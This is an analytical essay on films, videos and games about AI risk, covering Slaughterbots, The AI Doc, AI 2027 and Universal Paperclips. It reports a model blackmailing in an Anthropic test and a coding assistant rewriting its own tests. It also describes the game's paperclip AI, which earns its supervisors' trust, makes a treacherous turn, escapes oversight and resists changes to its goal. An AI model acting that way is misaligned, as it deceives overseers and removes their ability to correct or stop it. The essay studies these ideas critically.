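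Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, but that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Russell and his co-authors replied that mass production would put far better weapons on the black market, probably for less than the price of a rifle. Autonomy would then let a small group attack on a scale that only states can manage today. Within weeks, Scharre described an attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones and predicted more like it. No known terrorist attack since has resembled the film's, however, so its most frightening scenes remain speculation.

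They also disagreed about whether a ban would work. Scharre thought it would be useless or worse. Russell argued for one, and his main example was the Chemical Weapons Convention. He told Crowder that anyone can find a recipe for a chemical weapon, but nobody mass-produces them because of the treaty, and that a ban on autonomous weapons could likewise keep large quantities off the market. This is a good answer to the objection that terrorists ignore treaties, but it can't be tested without a ban, and chemical weapons had fewer military uses than autonomous weapons, so they were easier to give up.

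Scharre closed the exchange in February 2018, writing that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen because they have different expectations of "how human institutions react to technology" (CNAS, 2018). A film that makes a drone look real still can't show whether governments would control it.

### The sequel

FLI released a second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, shortly before another UN conference. In this film too, militaries use the weapons, but so does any group that wants to kill large numbers of a particular kind of person.

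The first film warned about the near future. When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the second in *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), it answered critics who had called the original unrealistic by saying that such weapons had already appeared on the battlefield. FLI was more certain than the evidence allowed, because it is hard to establish that no human was involved in an attack.

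The sequel differs from the original more in its ending than in its warning. It presents a way out, based on the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In FLI's *Special Newsletter*, Jones (2021) also asked readers to sign an Amnesty International petition before governments met in Geneva, and promised a discussion between Russell, Tegmark, the campaign and the ICRC.

The sequel offered a remedy, which the first film mostly lacked, so under Witte's model it should have been better at getting viewers to act. FLI's announcement reports the first film's view count and its awards at Cannes, but these don't measure what viewers understood or did.

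The narrower proposal also makes the campaign easier to defend. Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* now calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans, behave very unpredictably or escape meaningful human control, and for regulation of the rest. That would allow some of the defensive systems that critics of a total ban wanted to keep.

### Science fiction among the campaigners

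The Pentagon official who brought up Skynet assumed, as many people do, that campaigners want to ban killer robots because films have influenced them too much. Before *Slaughterbots* came out, the political scientist Charli Carpenter had tested this assumption in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* (2016) by interviewing leading campaigners in depth and observing them at important events.

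Carpenter found that science fiction had influenced the setting in which the campaigners worked, but had not driven them in the way their critics supposed. Everyone in the debate knew the same films, and those shared references made it easier for opposed policy groups to talk to each other. Scholars call this a constitutive effect, meaning that *The Terminator*, for example, is part of what "killer robot" means to the people arguing about it, including those who consider the comparison silly. They distinguish this from a causal effect, such as the film making someone join the campaign.

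Campaigners also used fiction deliberately. Carpenter cites a 2014 post by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". This is compatible with Carpenter's finding, because people can use a film to explain a belief they got elsewhere.

Interviews can miss a film's influence, because few campaigners would want to tell a political scientist that they got their policy from one, and they may not know what influenced them. Carpenter also observed their meetings, which helps, but she studied the campaigners, and her findings don't carry over to the diplomats or the public they hoped to persuade.

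People have since used the film's title as a word for autonomous weapons. Andrew Yang did so in January 2020 while running for US president, according to Slashdot's *Andrew Yang Warns Against 'Slaughterbots' and Urges Global Ban on Autonomous Weaponry*. Choussat (2026), in an article on drones as weapons of mass destruction, calls the ideal drone weapon "a slaughterbot". The political drama *Madam Secretary* also took up the subject in an episode called "Killer Robots". According to Hollywood, Health & Society's *Slaughterbots to Utopias*, the episode won its writer an award in 2020, and he later joined FLI's founders and staff on a panel about autonomous weapons in entertainment.

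### Nine years of talks

Governments negotiate about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also bans blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) traces the expert group on autonomous weapons to a decision at the convention's Fifth Review Conference in December 2016. *Slaughterbots* came out eleven months later, so it can't have started the process.

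The group's first meeting, in November 2017, ended with an agreement to keep talking. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined the countries demanding an outright ban, which then numbered 22. Russell called the outcome "a small victory" and said Russia was the most likely obstacle. He gave a ban within ten years less than even odds.

The Sixth Review Conference closed in December 2021, less than three weeks after the sequel's release, also without progress towards binding rules. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked progress.

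Support was much broader in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions aren't binding. In late 2024, 161 states backed a resolution urging the expert group to finish its work, according to Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement by 2026. Another resolution won 156 votes in late 2025, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, recorded that the convention's own annual meeting that November lasted 31 minutes.

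In September 2026 the expert group agreed on elements for a future "instrument" but did not settle whether it would be binding. Campaigners wanted the Seventh Review Conference, in November, to turn this into a mandate for treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) pointed to the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine and to growing public alarm. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations.

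*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Magnus Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the proposal. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and he clearly sympathises with that aim. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Over the week, American and Russian objections weakened the text, and by about two in the morning on the last night it contained only a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still refused. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

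*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the convention's 128 members will continue talking until 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short. Tegmark, whose institute had paid for both films, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year". The decision to keep talking makes Russell's pessimistic odds look sound.

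### How much credit the films deserve

*Slaughterbots*, a short film about arms control, gave the campaign an enormous audience and a word that politicians and analysts still use. It also made Russell's argument about numbers easy to grasp, at least for viewers who didn't see it as another Skynet story.

There is no comparable evidence that the film changed any government's position. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda endorsed a ban in the week of the Geneva screening, but campaigners had been lobbying governments for years, and no delegation is known to have credited the film. The later votes in the General Assembly are even harder to attribute to it, because by then diplomats had seen several years of real drone warfare, and the ICRC and the Secretary-General had called for a treaty.

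The governments that mattered most in Geneva already had a position, unlike Reagan when he watched *WarGames*, and each could veto the result. In 2017, Lee had recalled that governments at The Hague in 1922 and 1923 declined to outlaw bombing from aircraft because they wanted the military advantage, and he expected the same with drones. A film that portrays a weapon as cheap, precise and unstoppable may even make the weapon more appealing to a general.

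Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty should now pursue one outside the convention, as others did to ban landmines in 1997. Public pressure could have more effect there, because willing governments could adopt rules without waiting for Russia or the United States, though neither country would have to obey them.

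## What have recent films and videos about AI told their audiences?

Skynet, which the Pentagon official mentioned to reassure Russell, is the military computer network in *The Terminator* (1984) that turns on its builders and starts a nuclear war. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have already defeated humanity and keep people quiet in a simulated world while drawing energy from their bodies. Both films convey one real worry, that people could build machines and then lose control of them.

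The films are less helpful about how AI might come to harm people. Skynet and the machines in *The Matrix* treat people as enemies, whereas researchers who fear AI mostly imagine a system that harms people while pursuing something else. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (Tallerico, 2026) repeats an interviewee's comparison from a recent documentary, that people don't hate ants but destroy whole colonies to build a freeway.

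Viewers who expect dangerous AI to look like the Terminator's red-eyed steel skeleton may overlook a programming assistant that rewrites the tests meant to check its code. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the heroes try to prevent the war by blowing up the laboratory of the only company developing Skynet's technology. If several companies were competing to build it, destroying one company's laboratory would mostly help its competitors.

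### A father-to-be among the experts

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, is also the main character. His wife is expecting their first child, and he is afraid of the world the child will grow up in.

In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) divide Roher's interviews into roughly four groups. He starts with "doomers", who think AI may wipe out humanity, and they convince him. Among them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years and talks calmly about humanity's "abrupt extermination". Roher's wife then tells him to find some hope, so he visits "boosters", who expect AI to put a tutor and a doctor in every home. Next he looks for a way between the two extremes, and concludes that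 the bosses of AI companies hold the power. He ends by questioning Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined, and Elon Musk agreed to an interview but never turned up.

Roher decides he has become an "apocaloptimist", someone who takes the danger seriously without giving up hope. In *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*, Engadget's reviewer thought the film would suit people who occasionally use ChatGPT and don't know why it is controversial, but said anyone wanting new information should read a book.

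Roher interviews real people, but much of what they describe, such as human extinction or the end of disease, hasn't happened. They tell stories about the future, and Roher uses animation where there is nothing to film. Like a novelist, he also gives viewers a sympathetic hero with a decision to make. The evidence on narrative transportation therefore probably applies to this documentary too, although a professor predicting catastrophe may have an authority that a character in a thriller lacks.

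*Terminator 2* has one company, while Roher's film has several, and the race between them is central to its warning. Each company fears that a less careful rival will build the most powerful system first, so none wants to slow down alone, even if all would prefer a slower pace. Governments reason the same way about other countries. On this account, things can go badly without wicked people or a machine that hates anyone. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, explains this logic in the film and on the tour that followed. In a Democracy Now! interview for *The AI Doc* (2026) that October, he said the race would change once people feared everyone losing more than losing to a competitor.

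Harris wants the film to create that shared fear, which is why he compares it to *The Day After*. Unlike the makers of *The Day After*, he and his colleagues tell viewers what to do next. The film closes with his call to action and a QR code linking to a website. *The AI Doc*, a page from his Center for Humane Technology, offers a discussion guide, a campaign called the Human Movement and seven principles. Under these principles, companies should test products before releasing them, be liable for the harm they cause and avoid designing AI to mimic people. Governments should agree on international limits. Other principles deal with jobs, personal data and the concentration of power.

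When the film reached Netflix in September, the campaigners made simpler requests. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) asked supporters to share the film with five people and host a screening, and said that "massive public pressure" could change laws and incentives. Almost anyone can do these things, but fear appeals seem to depend more on convincing people that a response works than on convincing them they can do it, and the campaigners gave no example of such pressure working. Viewers who have just heard that humanity may die out might also doubt that sharing a film with five people would help.

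### A small audience, and no measured effect

*The AI Doc* took $646,020 in its opening weekend in 786 cinemas, and $1,271,825 after two weeks, according to The Numbers. At about $12 a ticket, the two-week total represents a little over 100,000 people, or roughly a thousandth of the audience for *The Day After*. The average cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets over the opening weekend. Fuster (2026), in *'You Can See Everything' Earns Largest Doc Opening in 13 Years*, reported that another documentary opened to $15 million in October, about 23 times as much as *The AI Doc*.

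The trailer did far better than the film, with 5.8 million views on YouTube. Many of those viewers presumably heard the frightening quotations but not the hopeful interviews or the call to action.

Streaming probably brought in more people, but there is no public figure for how many. Moore (2026), in *Sundance Documentary 'The AI Doc*, gave 15 September as the date for Netflix in the United States. According to The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026), the film missed the worldwide list of English-language films that week, when tenth place had 2.2 million views. It missed the list again the next week, when The Futon Critic put tenth place at 2.5 million. Netflix calculates views by dividing the hours people watched by the film's length, so its view counts are more meaningful than YouTube's. The film could have had a million views in each of those weeks without making the list, and a worldwide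 list is hard to make with an American release. When campaigners announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see the film, they were describing the number of subscribers, not viewers.

Nobody appears to have published a survey or experiment on viewers of *The AI Doc*. The closest study was done at a live event at Harvard in the month of the film's release. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people the same questions before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Of the 89 people who answered both times, those who knew little about the subject changed their views most. In that group, 60% raised their estimate of the chance that AI would kill or disempower humanity, and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate,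 and 20% lowered it. The study had no comparison group, the participants had chosen to attend, and Soares was studying an event about his own book. The result gives some reason to expect that the film would also affect newcomers most, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

### Hype, panic and false balance

Most reviewers liked the film. Their most common complaint was that Roher rarely challenges the people he interviews. Two of the harshest critics objected more strongly, for different reasons.

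The linguist Emily Bender, one of the interviewees, says she took part because she thought Roher wanted to make sense of the AI debate for his audience. She and the journalist Decca Muldowney call the result "hype of the doomer-booster variety". They argue that doomers and boosters both believe AI is or soon will be immensely powerful, and that a film that moves between the two groups never questions that belief. One speaker says without challenge that AI can create images "from scratch", although these systems depend on enormous collections of existing pictures. Another says that AI can uncover the patterns of the whole universe. Muldowney and Bender also cite a *Variety* report that the publicity teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were impressed by the film.

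They prefer *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary by Valerie Veatch that premiered at the same Sundance festival and also features Bender. Veatch interviewed about three dozen experts. Her film traces the statistics behind AI to the eugenics movement and covers environmental damage and the poor treatment of workers behind AI systems. These harms already exist, so viewers don't need to accept any forecast to care about them.

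Bender and Muldowney are right that Roher lets speakers make grand claims unchallenged. Their dismissal of powerful AI as "imaginary tech" now looks less convincing. By October, Democracy Now! was introducing the film by mentioning AI-driven hacks and other incidents since its release.

The other critic is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called "AI Panic". In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, she argues that Roher gives people with extreme opinions the same standing as leading scientists and doesn't tell viewers how extreme they are. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Connor Leahy, another interviewee, has called for a 20-year pause in AI development. Weiss-Blatt objects most to the treatment of Harris, whom Roher places between the two camps. The Future of Life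 Institute, which paid for *Slaughterbots*, gave Harris's centre $500,000 for work that included coordinating the messages of groups worried about existential risk. The film's producers have also said that Harris approached them about AI and that they chose the subject after watching one of his talks. This doesn't make him wrong, but viewers can't easily tell that the apparent moderate helped to start the project.

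She also disputes three statements in the film:

| Statement | Weiss-Blatt's objection | How well it holds up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI model learned to blackmail someone "on its own" | Anthropic's researchers went through hundreds of prompts and pushed the model towards blackmail | Strong. Nobody had to teach the model blackmail, but viewers needed to hear about the set-up |
| Selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI | Consumer, civil rights, privacy and many other laws already apply to AI | Partly right. Most of those laws govern the use of AI, and the speaker was talking about its development |
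| Data centres could leave people without drinking water | In one dry Arizona county, data centres used 0.1% of the water | Good against a general alarm, but a county average can't rule out a local shortage |

Bender and Muldowney want the film to include more about environmental damage, which Weiss-Blatt thinks it exaggerates. She ends by warning that the Chinese Communist Party is racing ahead while Western film-makers give airtime to people who want to stop. Harris says such reasoning keeps the race going.

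The makers defend the film's purpose more than its specific claims. Their official synopsis describes it as a "call to attention" that covers both the dangers and the promise of AI. Roher told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and was struggling to separate what he had learned from the rest of his life. He presents himself as a worried parent rather than a neutral judge. Harris, who hopes the film will do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change, says in Netflix Junkie's *The Next ‘Social Dilemma’?* that he makes no money from it. Tallerico accepts this sort of defence because he thinks the film's main achievement is to start a conversation, but he wanted Roher to ask who could afford the tutors and doctors that the boosters promise.

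Roher's film is an honest account of his fear, but it can still leave viewers with false beliefs because it doesn't explain how Anthropic set up the blackmail test. One sentence about the setup would have helped viewers understand the danger better without making the film less frightening.

### Films that blame the people

Altman is also a character in Luca Guadagnino's drama *Artificial*, which premiered at the New York Film Festival in October 2026. Andrew Garfield plays him as a schemer. The hero is Ilya Sutskever, the scientist who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others, and who struggles almost alone to stop what the company is becoming. In *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, Bogen (2026) writes that Guadagnino portrays AI as an extension of ambition, pursuing its objectives without hesitation or compassion.

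Nick Holt's documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which screened at the Tribeca festival in June 2026, has a similar emphasis. Holt interviews scientists, programmers and entrepreneurs who have changed their minds about AI, starting with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research made today's systems possible and who now warns people about them. Weitzman (2026), in *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review*, thought the people who made AI might be scarier than AI itself.

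These films explain the incentives of companies better than *The Terminator*, which is weakest on that subject. But a drama needs characters, and one about a ruthless executive suggests that a better executive would solve the problem. If Harris is right about the race, replacing Altman would change little, because his successor would face the same competitors. Viewers of *Artificial* could reasonably leave wanting a different boss, while viewers of *The AI Doc* could want an agreement between companies or countries.

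The history of *Artificial* also suggests why there are few films like it. According to Bogen, Amazon MGM Studios backed the $40 million production and then shelved it because Amazon does so much business with OpenAI. Netflix and several other companies avoided the film, including Focus Features, which had released *The AI Doc*. Neon, an independent distributor, eventually bought it. Studios that partner with AI companies have an obvious reason to prefer films in which the villain is an AI system, though one case doesn't prove a pattern.

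Critics and audiences may also disagree about such films. In *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, Zacharek (2026) found the film exhilarating as well as despairing. But Fuster (2026) reported in *Logged Out* that *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's film about Facebook, opened that same month to $5.5 million, a quarter of what *The Social Network* opened to in 2010. In *Does 'The Social Reckoning' Bomb Spell Trouble for 'Artificial,' 'Musk'*, Chitwood (2026) wondered whether people wanted to watch films about technology bosses.

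### Online video and who pays for it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee whom Roher interviews, led the team that wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems at a fictional company called OpenBrain take over its researchers' work and design their own successors. In one ending, the race with China continues and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down in time for people to keep control. In July 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours turned the scenario into a half-hour video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, which has drawn millions of views.

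The scenario avoids most of the faults of *The Terminator*. The danger develops inside an office, through software that does its job well, and managers ignore the warnings because they are afraid of falling behind. Precise dates make the story vivid, but sceptics can declare it wrong if the events don't happen on time.

Campaigners have noticed how many people such videos reach, and the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a drive to recruit established creators. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, got just over 8,000 views for everything on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects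 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A separate eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

The size of these audiences depends heavily on packaging. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about the same kind of blackmail experiment that appears in *The AI Doc*. It flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but the new title gave viewers an even less accurate idea of what the researchers had set up. Spartz now concentrates on stories about how AI might take over, because he thinks they evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

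Some creators want repetition as much as vividness. In the Manifund grant application *videos covering ai news and politics*, one creator argues that the case for taking extinction seriously is simple, and that the main task is to remind people of it more often during the day. Frequent reminders might keep the risk on people's minds, but they could also make people stop listening.

Paid creators don't always say what the sponsor wants. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode with ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us. He has also interviewed critics of AI hype on his own channel, without sponsorship. But a viewer who sees only the sponsored episode won't know about his doubts or those interviews.

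YouTube's *Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels* requires creators to declare sponsorships and other commercial relationships, and a label then appears at the beginning of the video. This works reasonably well for a single sponsored episode. It is less clear what a creator should declare after a fellowship or general grant, when the funder has influenced the choice of subject but no one has paid for a particular video. Viewers also can't learn from the label what the sponsor is campaigning for. Since stories can persuade even when their purpose is obvious, fuller labels might not make campaigners' videos much less persuasive.

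### Paying for hope

Technology companies have paid for stories too. In May 2025 Google and the talent company Range Media Partners announced AI on Screen, a programme to commission short films about people's relationships with AI, with plans to develop some into features. They wanted alternatives to the usual dystopian stories about AI. In *Sweetwater*, one of the first two films, Michael Keaton plays a man who returns to his childhood home and meets a hologram of his dead mother. In *Lucid*, a couple try to escape their lives with a device that lets them share a dream.

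Google sells AI and would benefit if audiences feared it less, so its films need a clear label at least as much as ControlAI's videos do. No published evidence shows that the programme has changed anyone's opinion.

Campaigners and companies also mean different things by hope. A film that shows how somebody avoided the disaster can give viewers the belief in a remedy that Witte's model requires. The slower ending of *AI 2027* does this briefly. A gentle film about a hologram might make AI seem less threatening, but it would give a worried viewer no idea what to do about a race between companies.

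## What can games teach about runaway automation?

In *The AI Doc*, Tristan Harris explains why AI companies race even when they would all prefer a slower pace. A game can instead put players in charge of the companies and let them find out whether they would slow down. Players have to work out a game's rules to do well, so if the rules resemble those of a real system, playing should teach them how that system behaves.

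The game designer and scholar Ian Bogost argued in *Persuasive Games* that a designer can make a case through rules, much as a film-maker does through pictures and speech. In *Lemonade Stand*, a computer game from 1979, a player who charges too much sells fewer cups and soon lowers the price, learning about demand without needing an explanation.

Players can master a game's rules without drawing the designer's conclusion, as Bogost found with *Cow Clicker*, his 2010 parody of Facebook games that he thought preyed on compulsive behaviour. Players got a cow, clicked on it, and waited six hours to click again. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) reports that the game drew more than 50,000 players within a few months, and that many of them missed the joke and played for fun.

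### *Universal Paperclips*

In incremental games, or "clickers", such as *Cow Clicker*, players collect something, spend it to collect faster, and often leave the game running while the numbers rise. Frank Lantz, who headed New York University's Game Center, used this format for *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game released in October 2017. The player is the paperclip maximiser that Bostrom imagined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), built by well-meaning programmers who made a mistake in designing its goals.

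The game opens with a count of zero and a button marked "Make Paperclip". Each click makes one clip and uses an inch of wire. The player sets a price, sells the clips and buys more wire. Nothing yet shows that the player is an AI. Schmalzer thinks the resemblance to *Lemonade Stand* lulls people into trusting the game, as Bostrom's harmless-sounding goal might lull a programmer. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* points out that, unlike in other business games, players must learn to put clips ahead of wealth, because money matters only if it leads to more clips.

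Soon the player can buy AutoClippers, which make clips automatically. At 2,000 clips the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification" appears, the first strong hint that the player is an AI. Unseen human supervisors grant the AI points called Trust, which it exchanges for computing power. It uses that power to invent advertising jingles, trade stocks and take over competitors. This part of the game illustrates an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which Vice summarises. He argues that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources, improve and protect itself, and refuse to let anyone change the goal, because all of these would help it achieve that goal.

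The player's best way to earn Trust is to cure cancer, stop global warming and bring about world peace. The only reason to choose these achievements is that the supervisors reward them. One player texted Rhizome's critic "I can cure cancer soon" and "my eyes hurt".

With enough Trust and processing power, the player can release the HypnoDrones, which the game describes as "Autonomous Aerial Brand Ambassadors". A message then reads "Full autonomy obtained", and all of Earth's resources become available for making clips. It is unclear what has happened to the people. Schmalzer explains that the screen shows only what the maximiser needs to know, which no longer includes them. Lantz planned this betrayal from the start. He said in PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before* that the player would do amazing things to prove its loyalty to its "human keepers" and then discard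 them as soon as it could. AI researchers call this a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well only while it is too weak to do otherwise.

After using up the Earth, the player launches probes that copy themselves and spread through space. To improve the probes, the player must give them Trust, as the supervisors once gave it to the player. A small percentage undergo "value drift" and lose the goal of making paperclips. These Drifters fight the player's other probes. The player now has the original programmers' problem of making powerful machines that keep their intended goals, but still sees it from the maximiser's side, and destroys the Drifters because they reduce the paperclip count.

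When almost nothing else is left, the Emperor of Drift offers the player exile in a new world, which restarts the game with a small bonus. A player who refuses has to dismantle the drones, the factories and finally the AI's memory, because they contain matter that could be made into paperclips. The button from the start of the game then returns for about a hundred final clicks. Omohundro's list of AI drives included self-protection, but only as a means to the AI's goal, and at the end of the game that goal requires the AI to destroy itself.

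### One clip to 3 × 10⁵⁵

The final count is 30 septendecillion clips, or 3 × 10⁵⁵. If a single clip became two, then four, then eight, the number after *n* doublings would be 2ⁿ. To find how many doublings the player needs, divide logarithms:

*n* = log(3 × 10⁵⁵) ÷ log 2 ≈ 55.48 ÷ 0.301 ≈ 184.

Halfway through, after 92 doublings, there would be about 5 × 10²⁷ clips. At a gram each, they would weigh slightly less than the Earth. The remaining 92 doublings would use up the rest of the universe, and the last ten alone would produce 99.9% of the clips.

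This explains what Vice's critic says happened to a friend, who had long been looking at a line that read "0.000000000000% of universe explored". Then the number moved, and within hours it passed 20%. With steady doubling, a counter with twelve decimal places would stay at zero until fewer than 50 doublings remained, and going from 1% to 100% would take fewer than seven. Anyone who judged the danger by how much of the universe was gone would see no problem until very late.

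Lantz told PCGamesInsider.biz that he loves clicker games because they turn exponential growth into something "you can hold in your fingers". Growth in his game is uneven, though, because players run out of wire, create demand they can't meet, or choose the wrong upgrades and wait for days. Vice's critic pointed out that this is hardly the runaway growth believers in an AI explosion predict. The delays may make the game a better model of automation, since real factories also run short of materials.

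### What the maximiser's player learns

*Universal Paperclips* is particularly good at showing harm without malice. Vice's *This Game About Paperclips Will Make You Ponder the Apocalypse* explains that our bodies are made of matter that could be turned into paperclips. *The AI Doc* makes the same point by comparing people to ants in the path of a freeway. The film invites viewers to picture themselves as the ants, whereas players of Lantz's game cause the harm and may not think about the victims until afterwards.

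Schmalzer explains this using the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's research on slot machines. Gamblers told Schüll about a "machine zone", a trance in which their worries and even their awareness of their bodies fade. Schmalzer thinks clickers produce something similar, because the numbers keep rising faster and faster. The player and the fictional AI also follow the same rule, which is to make clips. Lantz says an addictive game gives people first-hand experience of being "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal".

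The resemblance has limits, some of which Schmalzer acknowledges. A computer doesn't need buttons or a readable display to track its own state, so the player sees a version made for people. Players also have human feelings. Vice's critic felt "fear and grief" while dismantling the AI, which a real maximiser presumably would not.

Players may also decide the game is about something else. Rhizome's critic called Bostrom's idea a horror story about accumulation and complained that he ignored the economic system behind it. Vice's critic took the game as a warning about addiction and about institutions that chase the wrong targets. Lantz says he wasn't trying to convey a specific message, so neither critic is misreading him, but a campaigner could not count on the game to make players worry about AI.

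A teacher can direct players' attention. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes a course for 46 students at the University of Washington Bothell in which the game was the first assignment. Students recorded their progress and then wrote two or three pages connecting it to ideas from AI safety, including the treacherous turn. They also had to say whether an AI that perfectly fulfils its goal can be evil or whether its designers are responsible. Pisan makes no claim about how much they learned, and any learning might have come as much from the questions as from the game.

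Lantz leaves out how an AI gets its goal. The player starts with a button and a number, after the programmers have already made their mistake. In Bostrom's story people design the goal, but today's developers mostly train systems by rewarding behaviour, and they can't be sure what goal a system has learned. The programming assistant that rewrites its tests learned to do so because its developers rewarded it for passing them. *Universal Paperclips* shows players what could follow from a bad goal, but doesn't help them judge how likely developers are to create one.

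Critics of the thought experiment often question whether an intelligent AI would pursue such a goal. Rhizome's critic, for example, doubts that an AI clever enough to run the world would fail to grasp what its creators meant. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites similar objections, that turning everything into paperclips is hardly a sign of intelligence, but maintains that badly specified goals are a real problem, as when teachers teach to the test. The game offers a good answer to Rhizome's critic, which is that an agent can understand what people want without wanting it too. Players know that the supervisors don't want HypnoDrones, and they release them anyway.

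The game also leaves out human resistance, such as regulators inspecting the factories or engineers trying to switch the AI off. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that other agents would stop a maximiser through a suitable market mechanism, one that weighs what each outcome is worth to everyone. As clips used up more of the environment, everyone else would gain more from stopping production than the maximiser would from continuing, so the mechanism would choose to stop. But this works only if the maximiser has to obey the mechanism, and the AI in the game releases the HypnoDrones to escape that sort of constraint. The argument applies better to the early game, when the AI still needs customers and permission. Its supervisors could then refuse it more Trust, but Lantz wrote no rule that lets them become suspicious.

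Only the Drifters mount organised opposition, and a player who reaches the end has beaten them. So players practise overcoming resistance but don't learn how the disaster could be prevented. On Witte's model, any who do become frightened would have little reason to think anyone could prevent it.

### On the human side

*Horizon Zero Dawn* (Guerrilla Games, also 2017) reverses the roles. The player is Aloy, a hunter who lives centuries after civilisation collapsed, in a wilderness full of animal-like machines. She gradually learns that a company had sold armies robots that could fight without human control, build copies of themselves and turn living things into fuel. One group of robots stopped taking orders. Because the company had deliberately built them without a back door, nobody could break their codes before they stripped the Earth of life.

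The story combines two dangers that *Slaughterbots* and *Universal Paperclips* treat separately. The robots are autonomous weapons, and they become runaway automation when their owners can't recall them. The story also gives a reason for the missing off switch, which Lantz doesn't do. If a manufacturer can disable a weapon, an enemy might be able to as well, so the manufacturer could have a commercial motive for leaving the switch out.

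But Aloy discovers most of this through recordings and conversations, as she might in a film. During play, people practise stalking machines, shooting off their parts and using the scrap to make better equipment. If Bogost is right that games persuade through their rules, *Horizon Zero Dawn* should teach hunting more effectively than arms control. Its story may still persuade, because players spend dozens of hours absorbed in the life of a likeable heroine, and similar absorption shifted readers' beliefs in Green and Brock's experiments. Players also get to resist the machines and win, although fighting with a bow offers little guidance for policy.

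### Role-playing the race

People who might have to make decisions about AI can play *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) conceived it after a three-person exercise in 2017 that "did not end well". According to CSER, the developers want to make radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society irreversibly, feel more plausible to policy teams and students. They also want to teach lessons from AI governance research and study how players think.

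A game usually has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), players typically form four teams representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Each turn covers two years, and many games cover ten to fourteen. Teams develop technologies and take other actions, openly or in secret, while a facilitator works out the consequences. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the developers, told Axios that attempts to make the game much shorter had failed, and that online players tended to lose interest or answer emails.

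Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reported on 43 games over four years and described twelve recurring patterns. Companies usually began to race. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were losing the race sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. An earlier paper, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), found that games seldom ended well for all players unless they cooperated on safety, and that agreements were easier to reach early.

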